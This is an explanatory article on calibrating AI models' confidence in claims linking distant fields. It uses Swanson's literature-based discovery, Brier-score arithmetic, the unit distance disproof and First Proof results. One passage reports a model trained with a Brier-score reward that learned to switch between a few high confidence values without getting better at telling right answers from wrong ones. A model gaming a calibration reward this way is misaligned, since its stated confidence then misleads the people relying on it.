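# Calibrating AI models' confidence in claims that connect distant fields

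## Cross-field claims and what calibrated confidence means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in nearly every field of study. A single model can therefore propose links between subjects that few people know together, so few people can check them. A *cross-field claim* is a claim that a fact, method or structure from one field (the *source field*) holds or works in another, distant field (the *target field*). Some of these claims lead to discoveries and some are nonsense. Readers can't tell which from the tone, because language models give right and wrong answers in the same polished, confident manner, as Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) point out in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. An accurate *stated confidence*, meaning the probability or the wording of certainty that a model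 gives in its answer, would be a better guide, but it is unusually hard to achieve for cross-field claims.

### One claim in four parts

Nineteenth-century physicists knew that a tuning fork takes up and gives off vibrations at frequencies of its own. They also knew that a glowing gas emits light only at certain sharp frequencies, its spectral lines. Some of them put the two together and treated atoms as tiny tuning forks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* recounts, they then searched the spectra for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator, the physicist's model of a regularly vibrating body. Their claim comes apart into four pieces:

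- the fact in the source field (acoustics): forks resonate at frequencies of their own;
- the fact in the target field (spectroscopy): gases emit light at discrete frequencies;
- the *mapping*, or stated correspondence between the two fields: atom for fork, light for sound, spectral line for tone;
- the conclusion carried over: spectral lines follow the patterns of a harmonic oscillator.

Quantum theory later gave atomic spectra an entirely different explanation. Both facts were still true, but the mapping no longer held, so the conclusion lost its support. Gentner (2025), who developed the structure-mapping theory of how people line up two sets of relations, treats this in *Analogy* as a normal hazard. An analogy yields candidate inferences, and somebody still has to check them against what is known in the target field.

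Now put numbers on a fresh claim of the same shape. Say the source fact has a probability of 0.95. Given that, the target fact also has 0.95. Given both facts, the mapping holds with probability 0.7, and given all of that, the step from the mapping to the conclusion is sound with probability 0.6. The chance that the whole argument holds is the product:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38

A specialist in either field, looking only at the fact from their own field, would call it nearly certain. The argument as a whole is still more likely to fail than to hold. Even without multiplying, the conjunction rule of probability limits the argument's probability to 0.6, since a combination of statements cannot be more probable than any one of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that intuitive judgment often breaks this rule, because a combination can seem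 more typical than one of its parts. A well-told analogy has the same advantage over a bare list of its four parts.

### What 0.38 measures

The product is the probability that the argument holds. It is not yet the probability that the conclusion is true, because a bad argument can land on a true conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula that connects the two, with X for the conclusion and A for the event that the argument is sound:

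P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

They were writing about catastrophes. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The report's argument is almost surely sound, and a possible flaw matters only because the reported probability is so small. In a cross-field claim, a possible flaw matters simply because the argument fails 62% of the time.

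P(X) therefore depends heavily on how likely the conclusion is when the argument fails. A sensible starting value is the *base rate*, the share of claims of that kind that turn out true, but it may need adjusting because the way an argument fails can itself be informative. If the claim is that some compound treats some disease, and one such guess in a hundred is right, then P(X) is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.01, or about 0.39. If the claim is instead a yes-or-no question that was at even odds before anyone thought of the analogy, the same four numbers give a P(X) of about 0.69.

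The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this style of multiplying probabilities in a post from the 2016 American primaries, calling it the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, given each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the rest, while prediction markets stood at 74%. Yudkowsky argued that people multiply unconditional probabilities, forget other routes to the same result, and avoid probabilities near 1, so anyone can push any claim towards zero by listing more stages. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely.

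Kaufman's reply seems right but incomplete. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and the problem is the numbers people put into it. Conditional probabilities and the second half of the formula above address the first two complaints, but the third is still a risk. Someone who splits the mapping into six correspondences and gives each an independent probability of 0.9 has cut the mapping's probability to 0.53, perhaps without learning anything about it. For most purposes, four parts are enough.

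In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether language models handle such sums consistently. He asked seven models for the probability of a claim and then, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of the pieces, and compared each direct answer with the one the pieces imply. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The weaker models did worst when a claim was true only if several sub-claims were all true, one sub-claim connected the others, and the evidence came in words instead of figures. On these claims, the gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 was equivalent to about 16 and 20 points near the middle of the scale, compared with 2 or 3 points on verbal puzzles about a single faulty part. A sub-claim that connects others looks much like a mapping, but Potash's items were invented facts with computable answers, which are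 very different from scientific analogies. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

### Calibration, discrimination and scores

A model's probabilities can be consistent but inaccurate, because the model can apply the product rule correctly to bad numbers. This is why *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the product rule separately from the two properties that compare confidence with the truth. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% should be true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, even if the probabilities are too high or too low overall.

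A forecaster states 90% for each of ten cross-field claims, six of which are true. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. The forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each true claim and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each false one, which averages 0.33 over the ten. A forecaster who states 60% for every claim scores 0.16 on each true claim and 0.36 on each false one, which averages 0.24. This second forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing which six claims are true.

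| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Calibrated? | Separates true from false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 | no | no |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | yes | no |
| 80% for five claims (four true), 40% for the other five (two true) | 0.20 | yes | partly |

The bottom row shows the benefit of discrimination. Someone who can test only one of the ten claims has a 60% chance of picking a true one if they rely on the 60% forecaster, and an 80% chance if they pick from the group marked 80%.

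The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest, and so best, when the forecaster states its true belief. If the belief is p and the stated number is s, the expected score is (s − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when s equals p. This result depends on squaring the errors. If the score averaged absolute errors instead, a forecaster with a belief of 60% would expect a score of 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so it would have an incentive to exaggerate.

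Brier scores from different sets of claims can't be compared directly. On four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses as its baseline. This is better than the 0.24 above only because the questions have a base rate further from even odds.

A model can also improve in calibration alone. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that many others have since overtaken, with a reward that included the Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but it got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Before training, fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below one half, so low values rarely came up during training to be rewarded. The model mostly learned to switch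 between a few high values. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Why the mapping is hard to check

All of these measures need someone to supply outcomes. For a cross-field claim, the *overseer*, the person or system that has to judge whether a model's claim is right, needs to know both fields. A pair of specialists, one from each field, could stand in, but even if both confirmed their facts beyond any doubt, the chance that the argument holds would rise only from 0.38 to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the mapping and the step from it to the conclusion, and the mapping belongs to neither field. An expert on tuning forks has no special knowledge of whether atoms resemble them. The spectroscopist is better placed and can notice when the conclusion contradicts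 known spectra, but finding no contradiction is weak support.

Asking another model is of limited help. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) warn in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. Reading the literature is also laborious. Benchmark evidence gathered in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) indicates that checking scientific prose takes a lot of work for AI systems as well as people, and that it gets substantially harder when the evidence only partly matches the scope of the claim, as evidence from a source field nearly always does.

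How much this matters depends on how the claim can be tested. Some claims have an easy and decisive test. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the conclusion is a theorem and Lean accepts a proof of it, nobody needs to assess the mapping any more, because the analogy was only needed to suggest where to look. The AI-generated results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, have Lean proofs. But not all mathematical results do. About 42% of the top-line results in the 719 AI-generated manuscripts that OpenAI released that October had Lean versions, according to figures that Eigner and colleagues quote.

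A Lean check also certifies only the formal statement. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The accompanying proof was faulty because it factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write that proof in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound, although the theorem is true. This is another example of the gap between P(A) and P(X).

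Other claims have a decisive but expensive test, usually an experiment. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too. Confirming that it was a painkiller took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) contrasts machine learning, where experiments are cheap and feedback is fast, with the life sciences, where a claim may need laboratory work or an independent group of patients. These tests are also less decisive than a mathematical proof, because no amount of data formally proves an empirical theory without further assumptions, such as a probability model. Medvedev and colleagues argue that a human scientist has to approve those assumptions. Since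 an overseer can pay for only a few such tests, discrimination matters more here than in mathematics.

Some cross-field claims have no decisive test, and most of these are interpretations. Ancient Moche clay pots from Peru have odd marks on their necks. Present-day Peruvian potters who share a kiln use similar marks to show who owns which pot, so archaeologists have read the old marks the same way. The inference is reasonable, but no Moche potters are alive to confirm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy may be the only way to learn about the past in such cases, although some archaeologists dispute this.

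Some cross-field claims can't be scored because they are worded too loosely. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) screens its statements by asking whether a third party could decide yes or no without guessing, and it rejects words like "strong" or "comparable" without a measurable criterion. "Markets behave like ecosystems" fails this screen, but "After a dominant firm collapses, new firms enter at the rate at which new species arrive after a dominant species dies out" could pass if it specified how to measure the two rates. The vague version will never resolve to 1 or 0, so a model's 70% confidence in it can't be given a Brier score or checked against results.

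## Fish oil and Raynaud's disease: a medical link found by joining two literatures

A clinical trial can test whether fish oil relieves Raynaud's disease, in which cold shuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed in 1986 that it might. He had run no experiments, but had noticed that one set of papers described what fish oil does to the blood and another described what is wrong with the blood of Raynaud's patients. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles from the first set with 34 from the second. Virtually none cited an article from the other set, and nobody before Swanson had published the hypothesis that follows from reading both.

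### From A to B to C

Swanson later worked with the medical researcher Neil Smalheiser. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the inference with three letters:

- A affects B: a fatty acid in fish oil (A) can make blood less viscous (B).
- B affects C: doctors have reported abnormally viscous blood (B) in patients with Raynaud's disease (C).
- A may therefore affect C: fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

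Platelet clumping was another B-term, along with viscosity. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that fish oil reduces this clumping and that other papers had linked it to Raynaud's.

In the four-part split of a cross-field claim, the first two lines are the facts and the shared B-term takes the place of the mapping. Anyone can check that viscosity appears in both literatures. It is much harder to tell whether fish oil changes viscosity enough to matter to a patient, or whether thick blood causes the attacks at all. Different B-terms can also lead to opposite conclusions. Clinical and population data suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection by which it could make patients' cognitive problems worse. Their purpose in joining two literatures was to draw attention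 to a link between A and C that might deserve a test, and they did not think the method could "prove" one.

### The trial

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran such a test and published it as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules of either fish oil or olive oil a day. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who got which. They then exposed the patients' hands to water as cold as 10 °C and timed how long an attack took to begin.

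In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if fish oil did nothing, was 0.04. The researchers concluded that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma.

Those subgroups were small. Among the primary patients, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. They reported a p-value of 0.05, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which is commonly used for such small counts, gives about 0.16. The blood-pressure readings are stronger evidence. In the coldest water, finger blood pressure was 32 mm Hg higher in the primary patients on fish oil than in those on olive oil (p = 0.02).

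Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his method. The trial does support his prediction, at least for one form of the disease. It is weaker evidence that joining two literatures was necessary, because the Albany researchers justified their trial more directly, on the grounds that omega-3 fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. They may have reached the idea independently.

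Hardly anyone followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining and one was the Albany trial. The fifth reported no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinemia, a syndrome that can include it. Given this evidence, the claim that fish oil helps in primary Raynaud's is more likely true than not, but 95% confidence would be hard to defend.

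### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988, Swanson proposed his second hypothesis, that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. He found eleven B-terms linking the two. One was spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the brain's cortex. Magnesium can inhibit this wave, which may play a part in migraine. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than a dozen research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements.

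Two placebo-controlled trials published that year had different results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), which covered 81 patients, attacks became 41.6% less frequent with magnesium and 15.8% with placebo. In *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996), the researchers stopped the trial early, after 69 patients, because ten people in each group had responded. The trials used different doses and definitions of success, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018), a systematic review, included five trials that met its quality standard. Three were positive, including one of the two best, and the reviewers rated magnesium "possibly effective". Thirty years after Swanson's paper, a scorer would still find it hard to decide whether to mark his claim true (1) or false (0).

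The eleven connections should have counted for less than they seem to, because magnesium takes part in so many bodily processes that a diligent reader could probably connect it to almost any disease. Wren notes more generally that broad terms share connections with nearly everything, so a raw count of B-terms favours vague links. Treating the eleven connections as independent would therefore overstate the hypothesis's probability, which would be 91% if each had a 20% chance of being sound and one sound connection were enough.

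### How often such links hold

Nobody knows what share of the hypotheses from literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of Swanson's work, are correct. Four practitioners, including Smalheiser and Hahn-Powell, estimate that about 25 specific hypotheses have been published and say only that "some" have been tested and confirmed. *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy on literature based discovery* counts fewer than ten published discoveries. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, complains that for three decades researchers have judged new systems mostly by whether they can rediscover the same few links. Moreau adds that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine, which gave him a personal reason to keep looking. Calculating a success rate for Swanson would also require knowing how many pairs of literatures he tried and dropped.

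Preiss and Stevenson (2017) ran one large-scale test in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*. They had a program generate A–C pairs from medical papers published up to the end of 2005, and counted how many appeared as new relations in papers from 2006 to 2015. With their best filter, the program generated 131,199,050 pairs, of which 213,193 (0.16%) appeared. The share of true pairs could be higher, because some true links were still undiscovered in 2015 and others were too obvious to publish. It could also be lower, because tests of this kind, Moreau objects, often count terms that merely occur together, as "Ebolavirus" and "professional burnout" do in the medical database Medline.

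Preiss and Stevenson also tried to reproduce Swanson's first discovery from papers published before it. In one run, the program connected Raynaud's disease with fish oil, but through only two B-terms, "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Neither term supports the connection, so a reader who saw only the program's reasonable conclusion would have given it too much credit.

Ranking the candidates does not help much either. When Wren ranked the terms indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of B-terms they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. On a measure designed to favour specific connections, it came 1,512th. Magnesium did better for migraine, at 166th and 458th. According to Smalheiser and colleagues, a hypothesis further from current knowledge is more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true. A model's confidence should therefore usually be lowest for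 the links that readers find most exciting.

### Searching every pair of fields

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that someone who knows N fields can look for useful links at N(N − 1)/2 intersections, so each new field adds more opportunities than the last. He says that most of his contributions came from applying knowledge from one field to another, and that academia neglects such work for social reasons. Researchers in field B will reject an expert's version of field A if it differs from the simplified version they know. Organisers of an event on both fields invite the most prestigious people from each, who have seldom worked on the intersection.

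Hanson therefore suggests having language models search pairs of distant fields for conflicting views and replace them with consistent ones. He grants that models may not reason well enough for this yet. Current use of AI seems to do the opposite. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers, in which AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

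Even a model that reasons well could produce mostly false links between fields if true links are rare. A hundred fields give 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose the model proposes one link for each pair and 1% of the links, about 50, are true. If a check passes 90% of true links and 10% of false ones, about 45 true links pass, along with 490 of the 4,900 false ones. Only about 8% of the 535 links that pass are true.

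Odds give the same result faster. Before the check, the odds that a link is true are 1 to 99. A true link is nine times as likely to pass as a false one, so the odds after passing are 9 to 99, a probability of 1 in 12. A model that reports 90% confidence in each link that passes, because its check is "90% accurate", leaves out the base rate. Its Brier score on those links would be about 0.74, compared with 0.08 for a model that reports 8%.

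| Change to the example | Share of passing links that are true |
|---|---|
| No change | 8% |
| The check passes every true link | 9% |
| The check passes 1% of false links instead of 10% | 48% |
| 10% of the proposed links are true instead of 1% | 50% |
| A second, independent check of the same quality | 45% |
| A second check that passes 90% of true links and half of the false ones that got past the first | 14% |

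Rejecting more false links helps a lot, while accepting more true ones makes almost no difference. Adding a second check also helps a lot, provided that it makes different mistakes from the first. A second language model trained on much the same text may share many of the first one's mistakes, which would put it closer to the bottom row than to the row above.

The search can still be worthwhile when only 8% of the links that pass the check are true. An overseer testing those links would need about 12 tests to find each true one, compared with 100 without the check. That is practical if each test takes an afternoon, but much less so if each is a clinical trial. Hanson might also argue that the 1% base rate is too low, since he thinks established tools from other disciplines are more reliable than contrarian ideas from within one. The evidence from medicine, however, suggests a lower rate.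 If the base rate were Preiss and Stevenson's 0.16%, about 1.4% of the links that passed the same check would be true.

One way to raise the base rate is to search for a narrower kind of link. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) describes a system that looks for papers solving the same computational problem under different names. Engineers, for example, use the term "Kalman filter" where drug researchers use "Bayesian forecasting." Claude Haiku, a small, cheap model from Anthropic, rewrote each paper without its field's vocabulary or the names of its methods, and a text search then compared the results. A cheap model did better at this task than a frontier one because its labels were more consistent.

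Kulikowski ran the system on 501 papers and excluded the matching pairs that had been planted there. Three language-model judges, blind to how the pairs had been chosen, rated 8 of the top 30 as genuine candidates, compared with none of 30 random pairs. The sample was small, and no humans judged the pairs. The four cases in which Kulikowski transferred a method are better evidence. In one, a standard open-source solver reproduced the output of specialised software for setting drug doses. Researchers can test this kind of mapping by running two programs on the same data, which Swanson could not do with blood viscosity. Kulikowski also cites concurrent work that restates a research goal as field-neutral problems.

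### Distance, surprise and success

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether researchers' work has more impact when they cross fields. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work and found that the impact of their new work "steeply declines" with distance. The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). Researchers who moved far had more difficulty publishing their papers, received fewer citations and were less likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations. But Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, modelled tens of millions of papers and patents and found that unexpected combinations of topics and cited journals predicted a place in the top 10%. Shi and Evans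 associate such combinations with outsiders from distant disciplines.

The studies' results likely differ because they measure different kinds of distance. Hill and colleagues measure how far a paper is from its author's past work, while Shi and Evans measure how unusual its combination of ingredients is. A chemist who moves into cancer research and writes an ordinary cancer paper has moved far from their past work without combining anything surprising. Hill and colleagues also found that papers in the top 5% become rarer with distance, so at least by that measure, distant moves don't trade a worse average for more big successes.

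Both results can hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of papers by researchers who stay put become hits. Researchers who move far write 1,000 papers, and 50 of them contain a surprising combination. If 30% of those 50 become hits and 3% of the other 950 do, the movers have about 44 hits. Their overall rate is 4.4%, below the 5% for those who stay put, even though their surprising papers become hits at six times that 5% rate.

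Part of the penalty may also have little to do with the quality of the ideas. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty as early as doctoral admissions, when applicants had little reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Admitted students who had changed fields were still less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact, so weaker training or fit may also matter. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review, suggested that the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences might explain some of the decline that Hill and colleagues found.

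Neither study gives a base rate for true cross-field claims, because citations measure attention, not accuracy. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which uses citations, acknowledges that they vary by field and respond to social dynamics. During the COVID-19 pandemic, papers on the disease had unusually high impact because so many people wanted information, but that impact is weak evidence that the papers were right. Similarly, text-mining researchers have cited and reproduced Swanson's fish-oil paper for decades, while its medical claim has rested largely on one trial with 32 patients.

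## The unit distance problem and First Proof: mathematical answers that can be checked

In mathematics, a proof can settle a link between two fields within days, whereas Swanson's medical hypotheses remained uncertain for decades. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model used algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers, to refute a famous conjecture in geometry. The model's confidence in the proof no longer mattered once mathematicians had checked it, but confidence still matters for the many answers nobody has checked. Several tallies published in 2026 give an idea of how many of those are wrong.

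### Erdős's question and the square grid

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős got more pairs by using slanted steps across the grid. A step of a squares sideways and b squares up has a squared length of a² + b², and some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. Eight steps have squared length 5, namely (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1). Sixteen have squared length 65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and 32 have squared length 1,105. Shrinking a large grid by a factor of √1,105 therefore gives every point far from the edge 32 others at a distance of exactly 1, which makes about 16n pairs.

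The doubling comes from the *Gaussian integers*, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. A prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 splits into two Gaussian integer factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of squared length 65. There are four ways to choose the factors, and each product can point in four directions, a quarter-turn apart, which makes 16 steps. Since 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, the two factors of 17 double the number of steps again, to 32.

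Each further prime doubles the number of steps, but the primes keep getting larger, and the grid has to grow with their product. Erdős's construction therefore gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

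### From one number field to a tower of them

The Gaussian integers belong to a *number field*, a number system made by adding the roots of some polynomial to the fractions. This field has degree 2, and others have much higher degrees. Erdős used more and more primes in this one field, while OpenAI's model used a fixed set of primes in fields of higher and higher degree. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof, which runs roughly as follows.

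1. Take a field of degree 2f, built by adding i to a suitable field of real numbers. Its integers form a regular grid in a space with f complex coordinates. Reading off one coordinate turns each grid point into a point of the plane.
2. In such a field, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Steps that look like unit steps in the plane are therefore also short in the larger space, so a bounded region of the grid contains many pairs of points that differ by one.
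3. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits completely in the field. Among the Gaussian integers it supplies one pair of factors. In the larger field it supplies f pairs, and choosing among their powers up to the k-th gives (k + 1)^f combinations.
4. Subtract the losses. Many combinations do not correspond to an actual number in the field (the *class number* limits how many are lost), and the grid becomes sparser as a quantity called the *discriminant* grows.

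If the losses grow no faster than C^f for some fixed number C, a large enough k outweighs them. The construction then has n points, where n is at most A^f, and at least B^f unit pairs, for constants A and B with B larger than A. The number of pairs is therefore at least n^(log B / log A), where the exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on f.

The difficulty is finding fields whose degrees grow without limit while their discriminants stay small and the chosen prime keeps splitting. Golod–Shafarevich theory guarantees that such fields exist. It describes a tower of fields by a group of symmetries. If the group has d generators and at most d²/4 relations, it is infinite and the tower never ends. Requiring a prime to split adds one relation. In Alon and colleagues' example, the group has five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of d²/4 = 6.25.

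The model's proof established only that some δ above zero works for infinitely many n. The simplified version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014. At that value, n^δ reaches 2 only when n is about 10²¹. The true exponent could be anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3.

### Why experts had missed the link

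Most of the ingredients had already been published. Mathematicians had used the same kind of tower to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, but those problems are about high-dimensional space, where a high-dimensional grid is an obvious choice. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, writes that applying the towers to the plane would have required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the argument.

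Few people got past the second condition. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered looking for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman did look for one, using fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because he would have had to balance so many quantities. Will Sawin points to a calculation that would have discouraged anyone who tried the natural generalisation. If the field stays fixed and the grid grows, as in Erdős's version, every field of this type gives the same main term as the Gaussian integers, so the choice of field seems not to matter.

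Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if somebody had assembled them and asked for one. Nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Gowers says he gave the conjecture a "quite low" probability of being false, and he thinks most people shared that view. One surprise doesn't make such an estimate miscalibrated, since unlikely things should sometimes be true. But it suggests that a model should give less weight to expert consensus on questions where the experts have mostly tried to prove one answer.

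Mathematicians checked the proof quickly. Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, verified it and then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory but had little experience with the unit distance problem. He was soon convinced. Victor Wang adds that the argument fits into a few pages at the level of a first or second graduate course, and that fewer people might have been willing to check a longer one. Because the proof spelled out the mapping between the fields in full, number theorists could check it without being experts in discrete geometry. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* reports that Bloom, Sawin and others soon used similar techniques to settle another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture.

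### How sure the model was

OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's *chain of thought*, the text it generated while working on the problem. The passages that Alon and colleagues quote are tentative and contain no probabilities. In one, the model suggests that fields of enormous degree may be a source of counterexamples and that they "deserve a closer look". The paragraph with the crucial idea opens with "Suppose optimistically that". Arul Shankar, who read the text, reports that most of it tries to build a counterexample, moving quickly between ideas until it reaches the right one and then working methodically. The model at least put its effort where the prospects were good. The wording is weaker evidence of its confidence, because OpenAI released a "rewritten summary", as Smithsonian Magazine notes, and rewriting can make a passage more or less tentative.

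OpenAI also published a chart of how often its models solved the problem when given different amounts of computing time. A model's confidence should match its success rate, but the success rate doesn't measure confidence. Suppose 20% of runs produce a valid proof. If the model claims a complete proof in every run, each claim deserves 20% confidence. If it admits failure in all the other runs, a claimed proof deserves nearly 100%. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the model claimed in the failed runs.

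OpenAI tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems," but its announcement also omits how many problems the collection contained and how many wrong proofs the model produced. Wood writes more generally in the companion paper that we can't learn from one success how often an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### First Proof in February 2026

A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to find out how often AI systems can prove research-level statements on their own. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first batch in *First Proof* (2026), with ten questions from their own unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages that had never been online. The organisers set no grading scheme and did not grade the AI systems' answers, so the results below are the judgments of the companies and the experts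 they consulted.

OpenAI posted answers to all ten. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct", according to Scientific American. Less than a week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more and withdrew the answer to problem 2 as incorrect. One failure in six is compatible with good calibration, since a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated at 90% will have at least one failure among six claims 47% of the time. But the confidence was that of OpenAI's staff, who had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked for clarifications after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts.

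Google DeepMind's entry, a research agent called Aletheia, itself withheld answers to some problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of two versions with different Gemini base models. Both answered the same six problems and left the other four unanswered, either because they reported finding no solution or because they ran out of time.

| Problem | OpenAI's view of its answer, 20 February | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
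|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | not vouched for | withheld | withheld |
| 2 | withdrawn as incorrect | correct | correct |
| 4, 6 | probably correct | withheld | withheld |
| 5 | probably correct | correct | misread the question |
| 7 | not vouched for | critically flawed | correct |
| 8 | not vouched for | inadequate | correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9, 10 | probably correct | correct | correct |

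Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia solved six of ten problems, counting the better of its two answers to each, which they chose partly using their own expertise. Nine of the 12 answers were correct, so a reader who received them all should have been about 75% confident in any one of them. Withholding answers also had a drawback, since Aletheia gave none for problems 4 and 6, and OpenAI's answers to those were probably right.

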